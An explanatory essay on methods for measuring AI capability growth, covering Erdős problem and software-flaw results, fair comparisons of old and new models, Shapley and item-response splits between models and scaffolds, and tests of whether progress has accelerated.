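Thomas Bloom keeps an online list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) counts 685 of the 1,105 listed problems as open at the end of October 2025. "Open" here means roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution and found none. Some of these problems may have had forgotten solutions for decades.

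Some apparent success rates are misleading. One project screened 700 problems labelled open and had 13 successes. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that 13 out of 700 is not a rate of new proofs, because the 13 include solutions that the AI found in the literature. The review also notes that a community wiki of AI work on Erdős problems does not give the number of problems tried.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) ran a more controlled test. Before testing any models, Bloom selected the open problems on the list that seemed most interesting and difficult. Five models then tried to prove or disprove the same 68 conjectures in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, up to $300 to spend, and no internet access or human help. The table compares the results with those of an earlier project by Tsoukalas and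 colleagues, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe.

| Test | Tried | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof search by Tsoukalas and colleagues | 353 statements | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each | 68 conjectures | 2 | 2.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, one attempt each | 68 conjectures | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, counting extra attempts | 68 conjectures | 5 | 7.4% |

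The first two rates are almost equal but reflect unequal achievements. Tsoukalas and colleagues tried every statement that volunteers had written in Lean, including variants and parts of problems, and their nine successes settled only four problems unambiguously. Bloom has criticised using the full list as a benchmark because many of the problems AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques.

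Extra attempts with GPT-6 Astra raised the number of solutions from two to five. Adamczewski and Bloom spent over $220,000 on all their attempts with this model, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run, so the average cost per solution rose from about $10,000 to $44,000. Another 56 conjectures remained unsolved after two to five completed attempts each. An announcement of only the five solutions would have been accurate, but readers could not have told whether the model solves most such problems or very few.

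### Do smaller models find the same software flaws?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* (posted by dominicq) quotes Anthropic's figures for one of these searches. A thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the most serious flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but Anthropic stressed that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

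In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort then gave small open-weight models the code containing some of the announced flaws, and they recovered much of the same analysis. Fort concluded that the system around the model matters more than the model. The article appeared on the website of AISLE, a security company with a commercial interest in that conclusion.

The main objection is that Fort had already done much of the searching by isolating the relevant code. A commenter on another forum added that the small models gave 18 true positives out of 18 but also 12 false positives out of 18. If those rates held for a program with 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, a reviewer would get about 6,660 false alarms along with the ten real flaws.

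*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* reports a contrary result from another security company, Semgrep, which ran several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in Claude Code and directed them to the files containing two of the flaws. None of the models identified either flaw, and they still mostly failed when Semgrep named the function to inspect. The prompts, the amount of surrounding code or the standard for a correct answer may explain the difference from Fort's result.

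AISLE later built a simple scanner that searches whole codebases without being told where to look. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the scanner repeatedly detected one of the flaws Anthropic had announced, even with very small models. AISLE already knew about that flaw when it built the scanner, so the new bugs the scanner found, which the software's maintainers confirmed, are better evidence. Smaller models can clearly recognise some of the same flaws when directed to the right code. It is uncertain whether they would have found as many, with as few false alarms, for the same money.

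### Running earlier models on the same problems

When AI makes a new discovery, the newest model may have gained an ability that earlier models lacked, or someone may have tried more problems. To tell which, researchers can run earlier models on the same problems with the same scaffold, prompts, tools, budget and number of attempts. This is like retesting old models on standard benchmarks, except that the problems need to be chosen more carefully.

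Suppose two models each have a 10% chance of solving any problem on a list of 4,000. The developer runs only the newer one, which solves about 400. If the developer then runs the older model on just those 400, it will solve about 40, and the newer model will look ten times better. But the newer model would also solve only about 40 of them on a second run. To avoid this mistake, testers should rerun both models on the solved problems or compare them on a random sample of the whole list, including the failures.

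For OpenAI's October release, a random sample of 400 problems would include about 37 on which the new model had reported a result. An older model half as good would get about 19, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Based on Leech and colleagues' estimate, running the older model would cost $40,000 to $400,000. OpenAI would probably have to run the test itself, because it published the prompts for only ten of the results.

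*FrontierMath Erdős* comes close to this design. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures in its benchmark run, and when Adamczewski and Bloom reran it on those two, it succeeded in all eight further attempts, each for less than $300. The four other models had each failed on both. If each of those models had a 50% chance of solving each conjecture, all eight of their attempts would fail only once in 256 times. This is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra can do something that the others, taken together, could not do reliably. The evidence is much weaker for any one of the other models, because a model with a 50% chance on each conjecture would fail both a quarter of the time.

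The three conjectures that GPT-6 Astra solved only in the extra attempts are less informative. It solved one of them in two of four attempts, and each of the other two in one of three. An earlier model with nearly the same ability could still fail all three if it had only one attempt at each.

If an older model does solve the problem, it already had the ability when it came out, and the discovery came later because nobody had tried hard enough. If testers used a newer scaffold, the older model may have needed that too. The two models can still differ in how often they succeed. One might succeed in one attempt out of 20 and the other in one out of two, so testers should report success rates and costs for both.

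When successes are rare, a failure by the older model can be very weak evidence that it is less capable. A model that finds a particular software flaw in one run in a thousand, on average, has a 37% chance of missing it in another thousand runs. Comparing all the confirmed flaws each model finds in a thousand runs would be far more informative than asking whether the older model finds one famous flaw.

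### Hints and published solutions

The comparison is fair only if the older model gets the same help as the newer one. Telling a model which function contains a flaw, or that a conjecture is false, removes much of the search. Even telling an agent only that a solution exists could keep it working on a problem it would otherwise abandon. If people guided the newer model, the older one needs similar guidance, which is impossible to provide if the developer kept the prompts private.

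Published solutions are a larger problem. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gave seven models 40 mathematics problems that had first been solved earlier that year, and required proofs in Lean. No model solved more than 7 without internet access, but the best solved 27 with it. In 167 of the 181 successful attempts with internet access, the agent had fetched a published solution. The agents failed to solve one Erdős problem in all 28 attempts without access to recent web pages, but solved it in 11 of 14 attempts when they could go online.

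Switching off internet access does not help if the solution was in the training data. For each model, Yao, Wang and Zhang therefore excluded any problem whose solution appeared before the model's training data ended. They also excluded problems first solved by a model from the same developer, which left only 15 of the 40 problems for OpenAI's latest models. An older model whose training data ended before a solution appeared has not seen it in training, so it can still give a fair result when a newer model cannot.

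The experiment also showed that agents with the same time limit can use different amounts of it. Each agent had three hours per problem, but the OpenAI and Anthropic models usually stopped within minutes. When the researchers told the agents how much time was left and made them continue, GPT-6.1 Sol went from 2 solutions to 7 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from none to 4. Testers who let an older model stop after two minutes could mistake its early stopping for a lack of mathematical ability.

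Developers are in the best position to avoid these difficulties. Before publishing any solutions, they can run their previous model on the full list of problems, using the same instructions to continue, and release both models' results together.

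## Splitting the growth statistically

Once testers have run an older and a newer model in both an older and a newer scaffold, they can divide the rise in the score between the two. Suppose they use the same tasks, token budget and number of attempts throughout, and get these success rates:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 35% |
| New model | 50% | 70% |

The score rose by 50 points, from 20% to 70%. If the model changed first, it added 30 points, and the new scaffold then added 20. If the scaffold changed first, it added 15 points, and the new model then added 35. The table gives no reason to prefer either order, so the Shapley method averages the two. This credits the model with (30 + 35) / 2, or 32.5 points, and the scaffold with (20 + 15) / 2, or 17.5.

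The method comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. With n inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the rise in the score when only the inputs in S have changed. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S change before i does. As *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) notes, this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total. Inputs that always contribute equally get equal shares, and an input that never affects the score gets nothing. Finally, the shares for the sum of two scores are the sums of the separate shares.

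The same formula can include test-time compute or access as further inputs, but the number of combinations to test doubles with each added input, from eight for three inputs to 32 for five.

### Interaction and the choice of scale

The new scaffold adds 15 points to the old model and 20 to the new one. This 5-point difference is the interaction, and the Shapley method gives half of it to each input. An analyst could equally well report 30 points for the model, 15 for the scaffold and 5 for the combination, so it helps to give the range along with the average. Here the model's share of the gain averages 65% and ranges from 60% to 70%, depending on which change is counted first.

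The interaction is also harder to measure than the shares. If each score comes from a separate set of 500 tasks, the standard error of the interaction is about 4 points, so its true value could quite plausibly be zero. The standard error of the model's 32.5 points is only about 2. Using the same 500 tasks for all four combinations would normally reduce both errors.

A drawback of percentage points for long trends is that a score near 100% has almost no room to rise. Log-odds avoid this because they have no upper or lower limit. The log-odds of a success rate p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50%. The four scores in the table become −1.39, −0.62, 0 and 0.85, reading across each row in turn. The total rise is 2.23, of which 1.43 (64%) is attributed to the model and 0.81 (36%) to the scaffold.

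These shares are almost the same as before, but the interaction has shrunk from 10% of the rise to less than 4%. The new scaffold multiplies the odds of success by about 2.2 for the old model and 2.3 for the new one, so the effects of the model and the scaffold are nearly additive on this scale.

The choice of scale matters more near the top of a benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which revises an earlier coding benchmark, reports results for three models in the same three scaffolds. Inkling scored between 84.1% and 91.6%, a gap of 7.5 points, while Kimi K3 scored between 96.0% and 97.7%, a gap of 1.7. In percentage points, Inkling looks more than four times as sensitive to the scaffold as Kimi K3, but in log-odds the gaps are 0.72 and 0.57. Kimi K3's gap is about 11 of the 642 tasks, so its exact size is uncertain, but most of the apparent contrast between the two models arises because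 Kimi K3's scores are so close to 100%.

Some interactions remain after changing the scale. In the ITBench results for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the overlap between the model's gain and the scaffold's is 18% of the total rise when measured in points and 13% when measured in log-odds. The Shapley method attributes about 19% of the rise to the model on either scale.

Percentage points suit a buyer who wants to know how many more jobs an agent will finish. Log-odds are usually better for a trend that spans several years, because the same improvement counts equally at low and high scores.

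### Item response theory

The log-odds of an overall score still hide the differences between tasks. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, and an agent has an 88% chance of solving the easy one and a 12% chance of solving the hard one, for an average of 50%. A better scaffold raises the log-odds on each task by 1, so the chances become 95% and 27%, for an average of 61%. The log-odds of the average rise by only 0.45.

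Item response theory (IRT), which test designers developed for exams such as the SAT, works with the individual tasks instead. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty b:

P(success) = σ(θ − b)

As in the time horizon formula, σ is the logistic function. An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 73% if the agent's ability is 1 higher and 27% if it is 1 lower.

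The abilities and difficulties are not known in advance, so a computer program searches for the values that make the observed successes and failures most likely. A task that only the strongest agents solve therefore gets a high difficulty. The program can compare two agents that attempted different tasks, as long as other agents attempted tasks from both sets.

An agent's ability here still belongs to the model and scaffold together. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, split it into a model ability plus a scaffold ability. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, added a third term for the particular pair:

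log-odds of success = model + scaffold + pair − difficulty

The pair term allows for a scaffold that suits one model better than another. It also absorbs anything else that makes a run better or worse than expected from its model and scaffold, such as a newer scaffold version, a larger budget or luck.

Bulut treats the model, scaffold and pair effects as draws from three separate bell curves. The fit estimates the variance of each curve, which measures how widely the effects are spread. Dividing each variance by the sum of all three gives its percentage share.

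### How much of the variation belongs to models?

Bulut applied this to public results from two leaderboards. The SWE-bench Verified data contain 83,000 task results, and the Terminal-Bench 2.0 data contain 62,682 attempts.

| Data | Runs | Model (%) | Scaffold (%) | Pair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 166 | 53 | 38 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, runs with one disclosed model | 109 | 68 | 24 | 7 |
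| SWE-bench Verified, connected core | 35 | 81 | 14 | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 143 | 88 | 8 | 4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, connected core | 98 | 91 | 5 | 4 |

The first row is unreliable because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds appear with only one model. Suppose a company enters its own model in its own scaffold, neither appears anywhere else, and the agent's ability is 2 above average. The effects must add up to about 2, but any division between them fits the data equally well. The program therefore divides the 2 in proportion to the variances, giving roughly 1.06 to the model, 0.76 to the scaffold and 0.18 to the pair. This division reproduces the estimated shares but is not evidence for them.

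Bulut's connected core keeps only the runs that can help separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. Bulut removed every run whose model appeared in only one scaffold or whose scaffold appeared with only one model. Each round of removals can leave other models or scaffolds with a single partner, so Bulut repeated the process until no more runs qualified for removal. This left 10 models and 10 scaffolds.

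Because the core is so small, the shares are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 54% to 93% for models and 2% to 39% for scaffolds. The core is also a different population, so the models' 81% share there is not a corrected figure for all 166 runs. Their share is higher in the core mainly because the estimated variance between models is much larger there (5.11, compared with 1.66 overall). The estimated variance between scaffolds differs less, at 0.85 in the core and 1.19 overall.

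Terminal-Bench 2.0 provides better evidence because more than half of its models appear in several scaffolds and most runs include five attempts at each task. The intervals are therefore narrower, at 82% to 93% for models and 4% to 14% for scaffolds.

Variance shares can make scaffolds look less important than they are, because variance is measured in squared units. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the variance between scaffolds is about an eleventh of the variance between models, but a typical scaffold effect is about 30% as large as a typical model effect. In the SWE-bench core, the typical scaffold effect is about 40% as large.

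Bulut also checked how much the scaffold matters by predicting each Terminal-Bench 2.0 run from its model and scaffold, after leaving that run out of the fit. When both had appeared in other runs, the prediction missed the actual score by 4.1 points on average, compared with 4.9 when using the model's average in its other runs. In a similar test on SWE-bench Verified, the model's average did slightly better, missing by 7.2 points against 7.4. On these leaderboards, knowing the scaffold as well as the model did little to improve predictions.

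Errors in the data can distort the shares badly. Two SWE-bench runs reported scores of 69.6% and 52.8%, but their task files marked all or most of the tasks as unsolved. Bulut dropped both runs. Keeping them would have raised the pair variance from 0.29 to 1.67, so anyone repeating the analysis should first compare the task results with the reported scores.

### Do model and scaffold effects simply add up?

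If the effects of models and scaffolds are additive, an analyst can estimate each scaffold's benefit once and subtract it from every model's score. Ge and colleagues conclude that the effects are additive. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) find that the ranking of scaffolds changes with the model, and conclude that no fixed correction can recover the ranking of the models.

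Ge and colleagues used AUC to compare several ways of combining the two abilities. AUC is the probability that a formula predicts a higher chance of success for a randomly chosen success than for a randomly chosen failure. On SWE-bench Verified, adding the abilities gave an AUC of 0.939.

This is weak evidence for adding the two abilities, because using only the larger one gave 0.937, and so did using only the smaller one. These formulas have very different implications. For example, if only the larger ability counted, a better scaffold would often not help a strong model. The formulas score alike because the predictions depend mostly on task difficulty. Bulut found that within a single run, predictions that used the model and scaffold ranked the tasks no better than each task's overall solve rate did.

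Ge and colleagues have a stronger result from Terminal-Bench 2.0. They estimated model abilities from runs in many scaffolds, and separately from runs in the Terminus 2 reference scaffold alone. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.974. The first set included the Terminus 2 runs, which would raise the correlation, but Bulut left those runs out and still got 0.95. Adding effects therefore seems to work well for ranking a wide range of models.

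Liu and colleagues tested directly for interactions between scaffold and model. Each test used two scaffolds that had both run the same two models, and measured how much the gap between the scaffolds changed from one model to the other. Six of the nine interactions were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

They counted solved tasks rather than using log-odds, so the ceiling may explain part of some interactions. For example, EPAM's scaffold beat SWE-agent by 95 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but by only 51 with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4. A constant advantage in log-odds would also produce a smaller lead in tasks solved at higher scores.

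Liu and colleagues found that EPAM's scaffold beat both Agentless and AutoCodeRover with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but lost to both with GPT-4o. Bulut's figures for GPT-4o are 26% in EPAM's scaffold and 38% to 39% in the other two. The ceiling cannot explain this reversal, because changing the scale never changes which of two scores is higher. The best scaffold also depended on the model in the GAIA experiment.

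The evidence for these reversals is weaker than their p-values suggest. The published figures imply that EPAM's average lead over Agentless with Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only two or three points. That average comes from three submissions, which solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. If EPAM had submitted only the weakest of the three, Agentless would have been ahead with both models. The statistical test accounts for the choice of tasks but not for differences between submissions with the same labels.

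Liu and colleagues also report that an additive formula explained 98.9% of the variance between 20 combinations of model and scaffold. However, the formula had 16 adjustable parameters to fit 20 scores, so a close fit was almost guaranteed.

In Bulut's analysis, removing the pair term makes the fit clearly worse on both leaderboards, so model and scaffold effects add up only approximately. A typical pair effect would raise a 50% chance of solving a task to about 58% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 64% in the SWE-bench core. Some of that increase comes from differences between scaffold versions and luck rather than how well the model and scaffold work together. An error of this size has little effect on an average over many models, but it matters to a buyer choosing one agent. Ge and colleagues expect adding the two effects to become less accurate if developers train more models alongside specialised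 scaffolds.

### Results from other crossed tests

Leaderboards contain only the combinations of models and scaffolds that people chose to submit. *MedicalHarness* instead ran all 25 combinations of five models and five scaffolds three times each on 107 medical tasks. On average across four kinds of task, models accounted for 58% of the variance, scaffolds for 12%, interactions between the two for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%.

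Part of the interaction is probably noise too. Averaging three runs doesn't remove all the luck, so a pair can still look better or worse than it is. Given the 18% for repeated runs, luck alone should contribute about 6 of the interaction's 12 points.

The shares in *MedicalHarness* also varied by task. When agents had to find facts in long patient histories, scaffolds accounted for 25% of the variance, or 40% with interactions. On data workflows that agents rarely completed, differences between repeated runs accounted for 40%, slightly more than the models' 36%. These shares are not directly comparable with Bulut's because they use raw scores rather than log-odds and cover only five models, all open-weight with 26 to 120 billion parameters. In both analyses, however, models mattered most on average.

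Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed nine benchmarks from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* in log-odds and could not tell whether models or scaffolds varied more. Their analysis gave each possibility a probability of about 50%. Most of these benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds, too few to measure the variation between scaffolds well, so the result does not show that models and scaffolds matter equally.

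They also calculated how reliably each benchmark ranks models. Leaving out some notation, their formula is

reliability = V_M / (V_M + V_MT / n_T + V_MS / n_S + V_E / (n_T · n_S))

V_M is the variance between models, V_MT reflects how unevenly models do across tasks, V_MS is the interaction between models and scaffolds, and V_E is the remaining variation. The numbers of tasks and scaffolds are n_T and n_S. Adding tasks shrinks two of the terms in the denominator but not the V_MS term. If V_M and V_MS are equal and there are two scaffolds, reliability cannot exceed 0.67, however many tasks there are. With six scaffolds, the limit is 0.86.

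Hardy and colleagues estimated reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking complete agents but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models inside them. On the least reliable benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, adding unlimited similar tasks would raise the reliability for models only from 0.148 to 0.153. A trend in the scores of complete agents can therefore be precise but give little information about the models.

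The choice of systems can also change how much scaffolds appear to matter relative to models. *ProductWebBench* (2026) tested two models in four scaffolds on website development and found that changing the scaffold affected the score as much as changing the model. Changing the scaffold moved the average score by about 8 points with one model and 10.5 with the other. With only two models, the comparison depends heavily on how different they happen to be, as it did in the earlier experiment with three closely matched models.

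### A share of variance is not a share of growth

These percentages describe why systems in a collection differ from one another, not how much of AI progress came from models. A collection can contain large differences that have nothing to do with progress, such as the gap in scores between small and large models released in the same month, or between carefully and carelessly built scaffolds.

Suppose a leaderboard has the same three models in two consecutive years, with abilities of −2, 0 and 2. In the first year all three run in a scaffold with an effect of 0, and in the second year all three run in a better scaffold with an effect of 1.

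| | Weak model | Middle model | Strong model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Year 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Across the six results, models account for 91% of the variance and the scaffold for 9%, close to Bulut's figures for Terminal-Bench 2.0. Yet the models did not improve, and the scaffold produced all of the growth in both the average and the best score.

If every year half the teams use a good scaffold and half use a bad one, scaffolds can account for a large share of the variance but contribute nothing to the trend.

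Bulut's SWE-bench runs date from October 2023 to September 2026, so they include several years of progress, but the analysis has no term for the date. The Terminal-Bench runs cover only October 2025 to May 2026, so the 88% there probably reflects differences between models available at about the same time much more than improvement over those months. A forecaster would be wrong to multiply the rise in the best score by 88% and call the result "model progress".

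### Adding release dates

One way to measure growth is to let the model and scaffold effects depend on when each came out:

model effect = a + g_M · (release date of the model) + deviation

scaffold effect = c + g_S · (release date of the scaffold version) + deviation

Here a and c are constants, and g_M and g_S are growth rates in log-odds per year. The deviations allow for models and scaffolds that are better or worse than others of the same age. If g_M is 1.5, g_S is 0.5, and people use models and scaffolds that are each a year newer every year, ability grows by 2 log-odds a year, 75% of it from models. Bulut's method already lets a task's difficulty depend on its software project, so adding dates for models and scaffolds would be a natural extension.

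The data must include old models in new scaffolds or new models in old scaffolds, and preferably both. If every team pairs a new model with a scaffold released the same month, the two release dates always match, and researchers can estimate only the sum of the two growth rates. They can get the data they need by testing new models in an old reference scaffold and retesting old models in new scaffolds.

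Each version of a scaffold also needs its own date. Bulut removed version numbers and treated all versions as one scaffold, which helps connect the leaderboard but hides any improvement between versions. EPAM's three submissions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 40% to 63%, and some of that range may come from improvements to the scaffold. Model versions need their own dates too, since Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. If budgets have grown over time, they need their own term, or the estimated growth rates will include their effect.

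This method also assumes that a newer scaffold helps old and new models equally. An analyst can add a term that lets the benefit grow with the model's release date, but estimating it takes many more combinations of models and scaffolds. Fitting straight lines assumes a steady pace too, which is a separate assumption to test.

### Chaining comparisons

Price statisticians have a similar problem because shops keep replacing the goods they sell. A discontinued phone, for example, has no price in this year's shops. Statisticians therefore take two neighbouring periods, calculate the price change for goods that were on sale in both, and multiply these changes together to cover many years.

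Testers can do the same with overlapping pairs of models and scaffolds. Call the old and new models in the opening example A and B, and their scaffolds 1 and 2. A year later, model C and scaffold 3 come out. Testers now need only B and C in scaffolds 2 and 3:

| | Scaffold 2 | Scaffold 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model B | 70% | 75% |
| Model C | 88% | 90% |

They apply the Shapley method to each year separately, in log-odds, and add the results. Adding log-odds is equivalent to multiplying odds, so the calculation is much like the one for prices.

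| Period | Total rise | From the model | From the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 2.23 | 1.43 | 0.81 |
| Second year | 1.35 | 1.12 | 0.23 |
| Both years | 3.58 | 2.55 | 1.04 |

Over the two years, 71% of the growth came from models. The gains from each year add up to the full rise from 20% to 90%, because the result for model B in scaffold 2 ends the first year and begins the second. The chain doesn't require running model A in scaffold 3, which might not support it, or model C in scaffold 1. It also shows that the scaffold's share fell from 36% in the first year to 17% in the second, which a single split of the whole period would not show.

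Errors build up along a chain. If the scaffold's contribution in each period has an independent standard error of 0.1, its total over nine periods has a standard error of 0.3. Testers should replace record scores with fresh runs, since records usually include some luck. Averaging over several overlapping pairs also helps, in case one scaffold suits one model unusually well. A model that only ran in its developer's private scaffold provides no link.

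When a benchmark becomes too easy, the chain has to continue on another one, linked through agents that have attempted both. Linking the two requires a conversion factor, because a log-odds gain on the new benchmark may not represent the same improvement as an equal gain on the old one.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, have done this for models alone, using the method behind the ECI. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula resembles the Rasch model, with whole benchmarks in place of tasks:

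score = σ(α · (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). For comparison, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 were 0.56 units apart.

The formula has no term for the scaffold. Ho and colleagues point out that the scores they took from other organisations were generally not obtained with the same scaffold for every model. If scaffolds improved over the period, some of that improvement is included in the 0.55 units, and we cannot tell from the data how much.

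### Has anyone measured the split?

No published study appears to divide several years of growth between models and scaffolds. The closest work divides progress between training compute and software. Epoch AI did this by combining the capability estimates with data on the compute used to train each model. As explained earlier, training compute and software both change the model.

An analyst could make a first attempt with the public leaderboards. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, they could add release dates to Bulut's formula, since 29 of the 55 models were run in more than one scaffold. The result would cover less than a year of submissions, and differences in how well teams tuned their scaffolds could distort it. SWE-bench Verified covers a longer period, but its connected core has only 35 runs, and Liu and colleagues found that only 46% of the submissions they examined had a single usable model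 label.

A planned experiment would be much better. Besides the versions and budgets already discussed, testers would need to record the release date of each model and scaffold. They should keep the result of every attempt at every task to separate a real interaction from luck.

The two-year chain above has seven different combinations of model and scaffold. Ge and colleagues cite a cost of $350 to $500 for an average run of SWE-bench Verified. At that price, running each combination three times would cost about $7,000 to $11,000. Access to the older models would probably be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

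## Testing whether progress has sped up, and why

Unless testers measure the effects of models and scaffolds separately, they can't say exactly how much each contributed to a change in pace. They can still check whether a trend really became steeper and rule out some possible causes.

### What elicitation does to a slope

Time horizons grow by multiplication, so it is easiest to count in doublings:

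log₂ H(t) = m(t) + e(t)

H(t) is the best measured time horizon at date t. The term m(t) is the part that the newest model would reach with a fixed scaffold, budget and level of access, and e(t) is the number of doublings that better elicitation adds. The slope of the chart is the slope of m plus the slope of e, so a constant e doesn't affect it, but a growing e makes the chart rise faster than the models improve.

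Suppose the best measured horizon goes from 1 hour to 8 hours in a year. That is three doublings, or one every four months. Testers then run the new model in the old scaffold and get 4 hours. Better scaffolds therefore supplied one of the three doublings, and the model's own doubling time is six months. Extending the four-month trend for another three years assumes that scaffolds will supply three more doublings. If they don't, the forecast will be eight times too high.

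Better elicitation can also make steady progress look like acceleration. Suppose better models double measured capability twice in each of two years, and better scaffolds add a third doubling only in the second year. The measured pace then rises by 50%, even though the models improved at the same rate in both years.

A single gain is easier to misread, because it produces a step that a short window turns into a steeper slope. Suppose models double the horizon every six months, and one new scaffold doubles it once more, exactly halfway through the period under study. A straight line through evenly spaced results gives these doubling times:

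| Length of the period | Fitted doubling time |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.4 months |
| 2 years | 4.4 months |
| 4 years | 5.1 months |

The true figure is six months both before and after the step. An analyst can recover it by fitting a line that allows a jump as well as a change of slope, but this takes more data.

How much more data is needed depends on the noise. METR says that the error bars on its time horizons have usually been a factor of about two in each direction. If those errors were independent, an estimate of doublings per year based on six models spread over a year would have a standard error of about 0.6. A rise from two doublings one year to three the next would then be only 1.2 standard errors of the difference, which could easily be chance. With 12 models over two years on each side of the change, the same rise would be about three standard errors. Real comparisons are somewhat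 more precise because the models attempt the same tasks, so some of the errors cancel.

METR's first hint of a speed-up fell well short of that standard. According to the essay *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report estimated a long-run doubling time of seven months and suggested, based on six data points, that it might have dropped to between three and five months in 2024.

### Four measures and eight curves

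By 2026 there was enough data for a better test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML. It fitted eight curves to each. The simplest was a straight line. Others allowed one break, bent upwards gradually, or rose towards infinity at a finite date. Another used one line for reasoning models and a second for all other models.

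A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data it had not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the results up to some date and measured the curve's prediction error over the following six months. It then added the next result and repeated the process. To check whether any single result determined which curve predicted best, it also repeated the comparison with each result left out in turn.

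Every measure except WeirdML showed strong evidence that progress had sped up, rather than following a single line from 2023 onwards. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall, with reasoning models starting from a higher level and improving about two to three times as fast. Several of the upward-bending curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so the exact growth rate is uncertain, as is whether the pace is still rising.

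The result also held when Epoch AI changed which models it counted. One version used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Another filled in the days between record-setting models, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. A search effect from the growing number of releases is therefore unlikely to explain the whole speed-up.

One reason to discount the winning curve slightly is that Epoch AI chose the candidate curves in 2026, when it was already clear that reasoning models had done well. A forecaster in early 2024 would not have known to separate reasoning models from other models.

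The date of the change is also uncertain. In data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began growing 90% faster in April 2024, while METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. If the April date is right, something else started the acceleration, but a few noisy results could easily shift the estimated date by several months.

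### Better models, more compute or easier targets

The split between reasoning models and other models does not identify a cause, because several things changed within a few months. Developers used more reinforcement learning in post-training, models began to write out long reasoning before answering, and companies used more computation on each task.

More test-time compute must explain some of the rise. The ECI takes each model's best score across thinking settings, so a model that can use a large budget scores higher. In AISI's hacking tests, the larger token budget made the trend about 60% steeper. But earlier models could not have used such budgets nearly as well, and extra tokens have made less difference on METR's software tasks. Plotting successive reasoning models at one low thinking setting would be a useful check. If the slope stayed two to three times as steep as the old one, a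 growing token budget could not be the main cause.

Training aimed at tasks with checkable answers fits the pattern better. Epoch AI points out that the measures showing faster progress mostly cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a program can check the answers. On WeirdML, a single straight line with no speed-up predicted results best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training for that setup.

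If models had started improving faster at everything, progress on WeirdML should have sped up too. However, WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real speedup could have gone undetected. It is also a single measure, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Training for checkable tasks changes the weights, so under the definitions used here the gain still belongs to the model. The dispute over whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or brings out existing ones matters more for the future of the trend. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about tenfold a year and expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of developers' computing budgets. A developer that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount 50-fold by moving compute from elsewhere. Once the share reaches 50%,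 moving compute can at most double the amount, and any further increase requires a larger computing budget.

### How a few tasks can move METR's chart

METR's time horizon chart is the best-known evidence of acceleration, but its most recent points rest on few tasks. Cotra (2026) discusses the case of Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, held by Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours (95% interval: 5.3 to 66 hours). The test suite had only 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

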